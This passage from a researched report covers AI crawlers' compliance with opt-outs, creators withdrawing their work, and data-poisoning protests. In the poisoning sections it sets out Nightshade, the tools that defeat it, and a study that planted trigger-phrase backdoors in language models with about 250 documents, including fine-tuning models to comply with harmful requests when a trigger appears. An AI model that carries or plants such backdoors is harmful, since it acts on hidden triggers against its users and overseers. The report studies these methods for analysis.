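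The result for ChatGPT is already out of date. Between September and November 2026, Chen and colleagues tested the search tools that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI offer to software developers. They gave each tool web addresses with a distinctive tag, so they could recognise its visits whatever name it used. Anthropic's Claude-User read robots.txt before fetching pages. ChatGPT-User never requested the file, so it can hardly follow the rules in it. Because the test sites allowed all crawlers, the experiment doesn't show whether Claude-User would obey a ban.

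These findings match what the companies say. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file, according to PPC Land, while OpenAI and Perplexity argue that the rules may not apply when a user requested the page.

xAI's program was the hardest to detect. It presented itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac and typically sent six requests for each question, from addresses spread over more than a thousand networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of the requests by hand and found that only 38 came from hosting companies, so most didn't even look like traffic from a data centre. An ordinary site owner could not have picked these visits out of a log. The researchers couldn't tell whether xAI's program read robots.txt, because they had no way to tag requests for that file.

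Logs also undercount how often an AI system uses a page. After fetching a page once, all three companies answered other customers' questions from a stored copy without visiting again. When the researchers changed a page, OpenAI's answers began to reflect the change after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could stay out of date for a day or more. An owner who sees no visits after withdrawing a page therefore can't conclude that chatbots have stopped using it.

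### Copies held by search engines

A chatbot may obtain a site's content without ever visiting the site. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace where the content came from. The researchers built 20 websites about invented people and businesses, and gave each visiting crawler a slightly different version. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot answered "Los Angeles", it had probably obtained the page through the second crawler. The researchers required at least two such matches so that a single lucky guess would not count.

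The researchers got usable answers from 18 chatbots. Ten repeated details that only the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave had received. This was expected of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, but Grok, Perplexity and Qwen also repeated details served to Googlebot, and none of their developers had publicly disclosed that source. A site owner may have to leave a search engine altogether to stop chatbots from getting its content this way. Six of the chatbots repeated details served to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, and one of them, Kimi, seemed to rotate through a long list of browser names.

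Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and banned all crawlers from the other ten. Over the next two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept repeating content from both groups. Only Duck.ai stopped in both cases. The other chatbots didn't necessarily break a rule, because crawlers had collected the pages before the ban. The researchers did not test a site that had banned crawlers from its first day. The practical lesson for site owners is to set the rule before publishing.

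### Ways into the training data

A researcher can at least partly check whether a chatbot retrieves a page by asking the chatbot about it. Checking whether a model was trained on the page is much harder, and the page can reach the training data in several ways even if every crawler obeys the page owner's opt-out.

Text from a site that has opted out can appear in training data even if every crawler obeys the opt-out. Another site may have copied the text, or a crawler may have collected it before the owner opted out. A developer that starts training a model next year may still use an archive from several years ago.

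A user may have brought the newspaper's page into a chat by pasting the text or asking the chatbot to open the page. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that trains on its chat logs could then train on the page, even if it never trains directly on what its fetchers collect. The newspaper's log would show one visit on behalf of a user, or nothing if a subscriber pasted the article.

Some companies also use one crawler for several purposes. In the 2024 tests, Meta used the same crawler names to collect training data and to open pages for users, so no one could tell from a log which of the two a visit was for.

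Finally, a developer may have obtained the page from a dataset that someone else compiled. Researchers have examined this route directly, because some large image datasets are public.

### How image datasets miss a refusal

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) audits CommonPool, a dataset of captions and web addresses for 12.8 billion images on pages in Common Crawl's archive. People had downloaded the dataset more than two million times by July 2025. It doesn't include the images themselves, so anyone who wants to train on them has to fetch them from the original servers.

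This second round of collection bypasses many opt-outs. A person downloading the images doesn't use the name GPTBot or CCBot by default, so rules against those crawlers don't apply. Lee and colleagues looked at 2.1 million images with English captions, all from the 50 largest hosts in one part of the collection. Of these, 313,920 were on servers that had banned CCBot completely by the time of the audit. The researchers suspect that the owners added the ban after Common Crawl's visit. It may also be that CCBot never visited those servers, because it only had to read the page that displayed the image, which may be on a different site with its own robots.txt.

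Spawning, a company that builds opt-out tools, has proposed a file called ai.txt that downloaders would check when they fetch an image. An owner could then refuse even after a dataset had listed the image, but only if the downloader checks the file.

Owners also express their wishes in ways that have nothing to do with crawlers. Lee and colleagues searched for several of them.

| Signal | How common it was | Why a dataset maker may miss it |
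|---|---|---|
| Copyright field in the image file's metadata | 2.28% of images | The maker has to download the file and read its metadata |
| Copyright notice in the caption | 0.21% of images | The wording varies |
| Copyright notice written in the image | 0.08% of images | Finding it takes text-recognition software |
| Watermark | An estimated 9% to 13% of images | Detectors confuse watermarks with other text |
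| Terms of service that prohibit scraping | 60% of images from the 50 largest hosts | The terms may be on a page that the dataset doesn't record |

The three kinds of copyright notice rarely appeared together, so a dataset maker who checked for only one kind would miss most images carrying the others. Lee and colleagues estimate that about 122 million English-captioned images in the full collection carry at least one. A copyright notice shows that someone claims to own the work, but not whether they object to training on it, so this figure isn't a count of refusals.

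Watermarks are more common, but software doesn't detect them reliably. The researchers labelled 955 random images by hand, found watermarks on 106, and tested four detectors on them. One detector had been 97% accurate on a standard set of test images, but here it found only 52% of the watermarks, and most of the images it flagged had none. The detector with the best balance of errors still missed four in ten watermarked images. LAION-5B, an older dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion, includes a watermark score for each image. In a hand-labelled sample, filtering by those scores at the usual threshold caught about half of the watermarked images, and two thirds of the images it flagged were clean. A developer could therefore try in good faith to filter out watermarked images and still train on many of them.

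Terms of service can be impossible to look up. Nearly half of the images from the 50 largest hosts were on delivery networks or web-hosting services, which store files for other people's websites. A photographer's terms would be on the page that displays the photograph, but CommonPool doesn't record which page that was, so users of the dataset can't find the terms. Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the page's address. Where the terms belong to the host, they are another case of delegated consent, because the platform wrote them and the photographer may never have read them.

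### What an owner can verify

With a server log and a few simple tests, a site owner can check:

- whether robots.txt contains mistakes, by running it through a parser such as the one Google publishes;
- whether a crawler read the file, and which pages it fetched afterwards;
- whether a visitor's address is on the company's published list, if there is one;
- whether a network block works, by requesting a page under a crawler's name with the block off and then on. Liu and colleagues did this with Cloudflare's blocking feature, which didn't disclose its list, and found that it stopped 17 AI user agents;
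- whether a chatbot can still repeat a page, by planting an invented detail there and asking about it later.

Only the developer can know:

- which of the visitors that looked like ordinary browsers were its own;
- whether it trained on a page that it fetched for search or for a user;
- whether it already had the page from an earlier crawl, another site or someone else's dataset;
- how many answers it produced from one stored copy;
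- whether the page is in the chats it trains on.

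## Withdrawing work: leaving, deleting and publishing less

Creators who opt out leave their work online and rely on developers to respect the opt-out. Those who don't trust developers to do so can delete their work, restrict it to logged-in readers or publish less in future. Because these steps reduce their audience, some artists prefer to keep posting and alter their images so that any model trained on them learns the wrong patterns.

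### Old work and new work

Withdrawal affects future models more than existing ones, since deleting a work doesn't change the models already trained on it. It also doesn't remove earlier copies, even if the maker of a dataset cooperates. BigCode, a project that collected public code in a dataset called The Stack, built a tool for programmers to check whether their code was in it. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), BigCode leaves a programmer's code out of future versions once it has validated their request. People who downloaded an earlier version may still have the code.

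Deleting an image is more effective when a dataset, such as CommonPool, lists only image addresses, because anyone who uses the list afterwards can't download the image from that address. Deleting a page should eventually remove it from chatbot answers too, though stored copies can delay this.

New work is easier to withhold than old work because nobody has a copy yet. Developers also need it more as their existing data ages. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a collection of photographs of New York's skyline, which needs new pictures to stay accurate as new buildings replace old ones. A photographer who stops uploading has no effect on today's models, but later models will lack the pictures withheld.

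### The Unsplash photographers

The same study has the best evidence on whether creators publish less when their work becomes training data. It concerns Unsplash, a website where about 360,000 contributors share photographs and illustrations, most of which anyone can use for free. In August 2020 the company released a dataset of 25,000 nature photographs for any use, including training commercial AI. It didn't pay the photographers or let them opt out, though they could delete their pictures or close their accounts.

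Many more photographs qualified than Unsplash released. Its database query selected pictures that software had labelled as nature and that the site's editors had featured, and stopped at 25,000. The query didn't specify an order, so the choice among qualifying pictures was close to arbitrary. The researchers could therefore compare 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 who had qualifying pictures but none in the dataset. They measured how much each group's uploads changed after the release, and took the difference between the two changes as the effect of the dataset. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a redesign of the website.

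Few photographers had left by May 2023: about 4.5% of those in the dataset and 3.8% of the others, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. (These rates come from the paper's table of results; its text swaps them.) Photographers didn't rush to delete their pictures from the dataset either. About 7% of those pictures had disappeared by then, compared with 9% of pictures outside it.

The clear effect was on new uploads. Photographers in the dataset had been uploading an average of 2.9 pictures a month, and the dataset's release reduced this by about 1.1. The drop was larger among those with several pictures in the dataset, and it grew over time.

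| Photographers in the dataset | Estimated fall in monthly uploads |
|---|---|
| All | 38% |
| With one picture in it | 22% |
| With several pictures in it | 45% |
| All, until August 2022 | 35% |
| All, after August 2022 | 49% |

People who earned money from photography also reacted more strongly. Those who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by about 1.6 pictures a month, compared with 0.7 for the rest.

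In August 2022 the release of Stable Diffusion let people generate images on a home computer, which may have made the dataset look more threatening. But that October Unsplash also launched Unsplash+, a paid service that bans AI training and pays contributors. Photographers in the dataset were three times as likely to join it as those in the comparison group, so some may have moved their new work there.

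The release also changed the mix of new pictures. The researchers used keywords to compare each upload with the pictures on the site in June 2019. After the release, uploads from the photographers in the dataset became about 5% more similar to the older pictures, relative to the comparison group, and had about 29% more close matches among them. Most of this change disappeared when the researchers compared each photographer's uploads only with that person's earlier ones. Individual photographers had hardly changed their subjects, but those with more unusual work made up a smaller share of uploads. This is a selection effect, in which a dataset changes because the people who withdraw differ from those who stay. Unsplash also lost a disproportionate share of its best work, since uploads that its editors chose to feature fell by about 60%.

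The main weakness of the design is that prolific photographers were more likely to have a picture in the dataset. Before the release, the photographers in the dataset had uploaded more than twice as many pictures as the comparison group. If both groups had lost interest and cut their uploads by the same percentage, the photographers in the dataset would still have shown the larger drop in the number of uploads. However, the two groups' uploads had moved in parallel for 18 months before the release. The result also broadly held in a model of percentage changes, though that estimate was sensitive to the most active contributors.

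As another check, the researchers found Instagram accounts for 1,084 of the photographers and counted their posts there, using at most the 20 latest from each person. Those in the dataset cut their Unsplash uploads but posted to Instagram as often as before. They were evidently reacting to something about Unsplash, not giving up photography.

The study can't establish what that was, because nobody surveyed the photographers. Comments on photography forums were mostly hostile to the release, but they came from whoever chose to write. The contributors had already agreed to give their pictures away, so people who guard their copyright more closely might react more strongly.

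Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue in the same way would have cut the flow of new pictures by 39%, which their introduction rounds up to half. This estimate deserves little weight because the same calculation gives a loss of about 19,000 pictures from the actual release, while 8,298 photographers each uploading 1.1 fewer pictures a month for nearly three years would come to about 300,000.

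### Stack Overflow restores the answers

Platforms increasingly sell AI developers access to what their users posted. Some share the proceeds. Shutterstock, a stock photography company, pays its contributors through a fund. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, made deals that let Google and OpenAI use its archive, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*.

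After Stack Overflow announced its OpenAI deal in May 2024, some users tried to remove their answers. ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* explains that they couldn't delete their posts but could edit them. One user replaced their highest-rated answers with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the text and suspended the account for seven days. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports the moderators' view that posts are part of a collective work and that users may delete them only in exceptional cases.

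Server Fault, a sister site for system administrators, was stricter. One of its moderators, yagmoth555, wrote that staff had told them to suspend people for 30 days on a first offence, without warning, because reversing mass edits took so long. The moderator also thought vandalism was a poor form of protest, because the company already published copies of its database.

The company restored the protesters' answers and went on licensing the archive, so the protest withheld almost nothing. Nobody seems to have counted how many people took part. The protesters could have withheld more by refusing to answer new questions, which moderators cannot reverse. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, suggest that falling contributions could undermine such licensing deals, whatever the cause.

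### iNaturalist asks for volunteers

iNaturalist is a non-profit website where more than 3.7 million people record wild plants and animals and help each other identify them. On 10 June 2025 it announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to build a tool that would use generative AI to explain how to tell species apart. The announcement implied that the tool would draw on members' comments. According to Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*, members objected to the technology's environmental cost, the risk of false identifications and the possible harm to professional taxonomists. Some said they would delete their accounts.

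iNaturalist kept the grant but made concessions. The next day it promised to drop the tool if it proved unhelpful or did too much environmental harm. In the forum thread *What is this*, iNaturalist's director, Scott Loarie, apologised for the poor communication and said the team was considering an opt-out. He also said the grant required a demonstration, which would probably use a language model.

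The demonstration appeared in December 2025, on a site separate from the main one. iNaturalist (2025) says it used Google's existing Gemini 2.5 Pro model to summarise comments and did not train a new one. The comments came from four staff members and 28 experienced identifiers whom the organisation had asked first. That answers one of the protesters' main worries, but iNaturalist doesn't say that the protest led to this choice. It had always planned to start with a demonstration.

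Together, the 32 people had written about 1.27 million comments, enough for summaries of about 150 species and other groups. A few prolific volunteers could therefore supply enough comments for a demonstration despite everyone else's objections. But members have recorded more than half a million species, and covering them all would take far more people.

It is unclear how many members left. iNaturalist's count of active users dropped sharply in June 2025, but the site had just stopped counting people who had left long ago but whose old identifications the system had automatically updated. One contributor to *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist's Community Expertise*, a later forum thread, argued that mass deletion also harms other members who have referred to the deleted comments and breaks up their conversations.

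### Protest or substitution

People also stop posting on a website because they no longer need it. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT has no reason to ask on Stack Overflow, which leaves other programmers with fewer questions to answer. This shrinks the public supply of data as a data strike would, even though the programmers aren't withholding data on purpose.

Measuring this substitution is difficult because Stack Overflow was already in decline. Poleg shows in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that new questions peaked long before generative AI. A simple before-and-after comparison, such as the 22% fall in answers reported by *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024), therefore mixes ChatGPT's effect with the older trend.

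del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, dealt with this by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered advanced mathematics, at which it was then poor. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The comparison stopped working after that, because newer models were better at mathematics and some were available in Russia and China.

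The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has continued to fall. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 in December 2025, compared with more than 200,000 a month in early 2014. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports 1,442 in July 2026.

A link between ChatGPT and a fall in posting doesn't prove that people switched to ChatGPT, since some may have stopped posting because they resented its use of their answers. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by looking for evidence that fits one but not the other.

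| Evidence | Expected from substitution | Expected from protest |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Posts fall when a capable model becomes available | Posts fall when people learn that their work is being used |
| Topics | Easy, well-covered questions go first | No reason for easy questions to go first |
| Visits | Fall along with posts | May continue, since reading supplies no data |
| Old posts | Stay as they are | Some authors delete or deface them |
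| People whose work the developer didn't use | Cut back like everyone else | Cut back less |

Most of the evidence from Stack Overflow points to substitution. The sharp fall began 17 months before the OpenAI deal. Burtch and colleagues estimate that daily visits also fell, by about 12%. They found no decline in Reddit's programming communities and attribute this to stronger social ties there.

The kinds of questions that disappeared also fit this explanation. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade 54,600 questions, mainly about the programming language Python. About 33% were basic before ChatGPT, but only 7% were three years after its release. Easy questions disappeared mostly from topics that the site already covered heavily, where a model would have had plenty of training data. In a separate study, described in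 Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. They suggest that answering brought less recognition as the audience shrank, but resentment could also explain the pattern.

Changes to old posts would give clearer evidence of protest, because someone who switches to a chatbot has no reason to deface them. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Fengming Liu, 2026) compared copies of Stack Overflow's sister sites from September 2023 and April 2024 and found that fewer than one answer in 150 had changed length. A similar comparison of Stack Overflow before and after May 2024 could show how many protest edits survived, though it would miss those that moderators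 reversed.

The Unsplash study best separates protest from discouragement by competition. AI image generators were equally available to both groups of photographers, so competition from them can't easily explain why those in the dataset cut back more. The fall also began in 2020, before such tools were widely available. Peukert and colleagues summarise a study of the art website DeviantArt, where contributors published 22% less after the site added an image generator, but they could have been either protesting or discouraged by the competition.

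Unlike protest, substitution can also benefit the developer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that questions people once asked in public now go to the company that runs the chatbot, which can learn from them while its competitors can't. A programmer who leaves Stack Overflow in protest but takes the same questions to ChatGPT may still supply OpenAI with data.

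## Poisoning data in protest

Withholding a picture leaves a gap that other pictures may fill, whereas poisoning data supplies misleading material. To work, the poison has to end up in a developer's collection, get past the filters and change the trained model. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but not yet all of them on the same poison.

### How altered images mislead a model

An image generator learns from pictures and their captions. Software called an encoder first turns each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Tiny changes to the pixels can alter these numbers a great deal while being hardly noticeable to a person. The model then learns from the picture as if it were a different one.

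Two free tools from the University of Chicago use this effect. The older one, Glaze, protects an artist's style. People usually copy a style by fine-tuning a finished generator, which means training it further on a few of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, explains that the generator learns the wrong style if the artist ran those pictures through Glaze before posting them. In the Glaze team's example, a model might treat a realistic charcoal portrait as a modern abstract painting. The changes Glaze makes are easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, and the tool does little for styles that generators already know well, such as Van Gogh's.

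Nightshade, which the group behind Glaze released in January 2024, can damage a model, whereas Glaze only hides an artist's style. For example, Nightshade can alter the pixels of an accurately captioned picture of a dog so that the encoder represents it much as it would a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures begins to produce cats when users ask for dogs. Anyone who checked the dataset by eye would see only a dog with the caption "dog".

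Poisoning had seemed impractical for large image generators, because earlier attacks needed poison to make up nearly 20% of the training data. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, pointed out that any one concept appears in only a tiny fraction of a dataset, and an attacker has to outweigh only that fraction. In their tests, 50 to 100 altered pictures could corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" also distorted images of related concepts, such as dragons. After the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one model, it could no longer generate meaningful images.

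However, they continued training an existing Stable Diffusion XL model on 100,000 ordinary pictures with the poison mixed in, rather than retraining it from scratch. In a dataset of billions, the same 100 poisoned pictures would be mixed with far more genuine ones.

The team behind Nightshade intended it as a deterrent. Its stated goal, quoted by MediaNama (2024), is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", not to break models. If cleaning scraped pictures costs more than a licence, a company has a reason to buy the licence. Shawn Shan, who led the work, told The Markup (2023) that this could encourage companies and artists to cooperate. He also confirmed that Nightshade can't affect pictures that a company has already collected.

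### Removing the alterations

The deterrent depends on poison being hard to remove, and several teams have found easy ways to remove it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They protected 18 pictures by each of ten artists, cleaned them with ordinary image-processing software, and fine-tuned a generator on the results, then did the same with the unprotected originals. Paid online raters compared pairs of generated pictures, one from each process, and chose the one that looked better or was closer to the artist's style. Raters would prefer the picture based on protected work about half the time if cleaning removed the protection completely, and almost never if the protection held.

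Glaze protected pictures poorly even before the researchers tried to remove it. When they used a standard fine-tuning program instead of the one Glaze's makers had used, raters preferred the copy based on protected work in 30% of comparisons. The makers' evaluation had implied 10% at most. The most effective cleaning method adds random noise to a picture and then uses an AI image-enlarging tool to fill in the detail. This raised the median preference rate above 40% for all three protection tools. A forger who tried four methods and kept the best result each time did about as well as one with unprotected pictures.

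The raters were not artists. The researchers had approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that would expose the tools' limits. The protection also worked much better for some artists than for others, and artists cannot check which group they are in.

Hönig and colleagues argue that better tools can't solve the underlying problem, because an artist has to choose a form of protection before posting, while a forger can wait for a method that defeats it. Updating the tool later doesn't protect copies people have already downloaded.

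The Glaze team's own tests confirmed that the noise method greatly weakened the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0, and the team released version 2.1 in response. But it pointed out that the method also destroys some of the original artwork, especially in faces and textured pictures. It also disagreed that imperfect protection is worse than none, arguing that antivirus software is useful even though attackers keep finding ways around it.

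Who is right depends largely on what artists would do without Glaze. Those who would have posted the same pictures anyway lose only a little image quality, but those who would otherwise have kept their work offline may be worse off, because Glaze has given them false confidence.

A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) defeated Nightshade as well. Because the protection tools are public, the researchers could generate as many poisoned pictures as they needed and train software to recognise the alterations. LightShed detected 99.98% of the Nightshade pictures in their test without flagging any clean ones, and could then remove the poison. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, reports that people have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times. It says the researchers want to warn those users and encourage better tools. Defeating image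 protection may no longer require special software, since *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports doing so with general-purpose models that redraw an existing picture.

A developer with a tool like LightShed can discard the poisoned pictures, which amounts to obeying an opt-out, or clean them and train on them, which defeats the artist's purpose. Both options add little to the developer's costs, which undermines the plan to make licences look cheap by comparison.

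### Why a hidden trigger differs from general damage

A study published in October 2025 seemed to show that poisoning language models is much easier than previously thought. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

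In this experiment, whether the backdoor worked depended only on the number of poisoned documents. It worked in every model with 250 documents and failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no noticeable effect on the result. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

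The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when they trained finished models to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Adding up to 100 times as much clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

The clean text probably fails to dilute the poison because it never contains the trigger phrase, so it gives the model no examples of that phrase followed by normal text. By contrast, general damage, such as making a model worse at chemistry, would require enough poisoned documents to outweigh the correct chemistry in the rest of the data, so the number required should grow with the dataset. Nightshade is an intermediate case, because its targets are ordinary words but relatively few pictures illustrate each one. Souly and colleagues didn't test general damage, so this explanation is an inference from how the attacks work.

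A backdoor is designed to leave the rest of a model's behavior intact, and in the fine-tuning tests the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Users who never type the trigger phrase notice nothing, so the developer doesn't lose any customers. Protesters who want a model to get visibly worse therefore need a different method, and they can't use the figure of 250 documents to estimate how much poisoned data it would take. The number of people who would have to coordinate also needs a separate calculation.

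Even as a test of backdoors, the experiment left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. The team put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a protester's pages would first have to be collected and pass filtering. They also didn't check whether the backdoor survives post-training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In a related test, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Commercial datasets are also much larger. The biggest test used 260 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3, although nothing in the results suggests that a larger dataset would protect a model.

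### Poison Fountain and the crawler traps

Poison Fountain, which attracted press attention in January 2026, aims for general damage. It is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate mistakes. Website owners who join the campaign send AI crawlers to the service, which returns a new page for each request. The pages look like normal documentation or working code.

The organisers of Poison Fountain regard AI as a threat to humanity and say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). They aren't seeking a licence fee or a better opt-out. An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies. The member also argued that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, which leaves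 only "weapons". Unlike data strikers, the organisers don't offer to stop if developers give way, so developers have nothing to negotiate about and a strong reason to improve their filters.

Crawler traps, also called tarpits, mainly waste a crawler's time. Each page links to more generated pages, so a crawler that follows every link never reaches the end. Two of the best-known traps, Nepenthes and Iocaine, appeared in January 2025. Nepenthes generates its text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text. The sentences sound plausible for a few words at a time but make no sense as a whole. Nepenthes also sends its pages slowly to keep the crawler waiting.

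*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a copy of the crawler trap Iocaine with an ordinary website of similar design. The researchers' crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the trap, each request revealed more than four new addresses on average, and 5,053 remained unvisited when the researchers stopped after 1,500 requests. Developers can avoid most of these wasted requests by limiting how many pages they take from each site, as Common Crawl does.

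### False pages in AI search

The Reddit community r/poison has attracted more people than Poison Fountain. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the community gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Members post invented facts in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. In their best-known success, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary for a time included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. One of the posts behind the claim also gave the vice president's age as 205, so the joke was obvious to human readers.

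The false statement almost certainly came through retrieval, though news coverage tends to describe such episodes as the poisoning of AI models. The search system found pages containing the statement, so it did not have to be in the model's weights.

| | Poisoned training data | False page in AI search |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | After the developer trains a model on it | Once the search system finds the page |
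| What it competes with | Everything else in the training data on the subject | The other pages found for that question |
| How the developer can correct it | Further training or a new model | Ignore the page or use better sources |
| Who is likely to notice | Possibly nobody, if it needs a trigger | Anyone who asks the question |

The DuckDuckGo episode therefore doesn't show that r/poison has changed any model. The same posts could enter training data later, but a vast amount of news about what Trump did after June 2026 would contradict the claim that he died that month. Less text would contradict false claims about obscure subjects.

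Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the technique is close to what companies do to promote their brands in AI answers. State propagandists could do the same. Ford also thinks developers will accept some poisoned data from Reddit because its conversations are useful for learning how people write. Reddit said it uses AI to find coordinated fake posts but had not acted against the community because the content was clearly satire.

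### What happened to the tools' output

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common these protests are and where the poisoned data ends up. They collected 931,640 posts written between November 2022 and June 2026 in 25 Reddit communities. Four communities discussed AI in general, and the other 21 existed to oppose, support or argue about it. The researchers used keywords and a language model to find posts about concrete steps against AI, such as blocking crawlers or altering images.

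They found 3,312 of these posts and called them "anti-AI actions". The name is misleading, because a post counted even if its author was only asking about or discussing a tool. About half came from the general communities, where people mostly wrote about software for detecting AI-written text, often in connection with schoolwork. In the other communities, 55.8% of these posts were about crawling or training data.

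Data poisoning accounted for only 151 actions, or 4.6%. That figure excludes most posts about Nightshade, which the researchers generally classed with Glaze as "image cloaking". People named Nightshade 465 times and Glaze 446 times, compared with 64 mentions of Poison Fountain. The study also left out r/poison, so it probably understates interest in poisoning. It missed most posts about opting out as well, because they rarely name a tool. The figures therefore can't show whether protesters prefer poisoning to opting out.

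Of 465 discussion threads about nine tools, only 57 contained a claim that someone had used one. The developer of Poison Fountain wrote more than half of the posts in the service's Reddit community and released 11 new versions between February and June 2026. Many website owners can point crawlers at such a service, but it depends on one person to keep it running.

The debate around these tools was often abusive. The researchers' language model classed 30.0% of posts in the communities devoted to the conflict as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. But after adjusting for how often each person posted, the researchers found that people who posted about anti-AI actions were less likely to write toxic posts than other members of the same community. Of the 14 posts in pro-AI communities that criticised cloaking, poisoning or traps, six questioned whether the tools work and none objected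 to them in principle.

The researchers studied the output of Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine. They first checked 322 Poison Fountain documents by hand. About 68% contained at least one defect, such as a made-up fact or faulty logic, and the researchers found no errors in the rest.

They then looked for the tools' output in Common Crawl. Reddit users had disclosed eight working addresses where a tool was serving generated pages. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three of them: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a trap that a blogger had built and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers owned all three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive. Two other sites, run by Iocaine's developer, contributed another 4,353 documents. The five sites together supplied fewer than 5,000 documents, while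 a single monthly crawl can hold more than two billion pages.

The next obstacle is filtering. Zhang and colleagues ran the text through the published C4, FineWeb and DCLM filtering recipes. The table shows how much of each kind of material survived. Little of the text from Iocaine or Nepenthes survived any of the three.

| Material | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
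| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 3.6% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain text survived C4 and FineWeb filtering more often than ordinary web pages did, partly because most of the raw web pages weren't in English. The filters removed it because of its format, mostly under a rule against pages with too many numbers and symbols. That rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often. None of the filtering recipes checked whether the text was true. In a separate test on a copy of the blogger's trap, survival under FineWeb ranged from 16.4% to 91.9% depending only on punctuation.

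Program code passed filtering more easily. A filtering recipe called StarCoder2 kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the poisoned code that the researchers had checked, 66.5% was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. But StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories rather than web pages, so the result matters for such a dataset only if someone uploads the poisoned code to a repository.

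The researchers also searched for trap pages in FineWeb itself, the public training dataset made with that recipe. Common Crawl had stored 36 pages from the Nepenthes site in the two crawls they examined, and they found one of those pages among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% survival rate they had measured for archived Nepenthes pages, so their copy of the filter seems realistic.

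The researchers did not train a model on any of this material, so the study doesn't show whether Poison Fountain has made any model worse. At the quantities found, general damage seems very unlikely. Commercial developers' filters are secret and may be stricter or looser, and companies that run their own crawlers may have collected poison that Common Crawl didn't.

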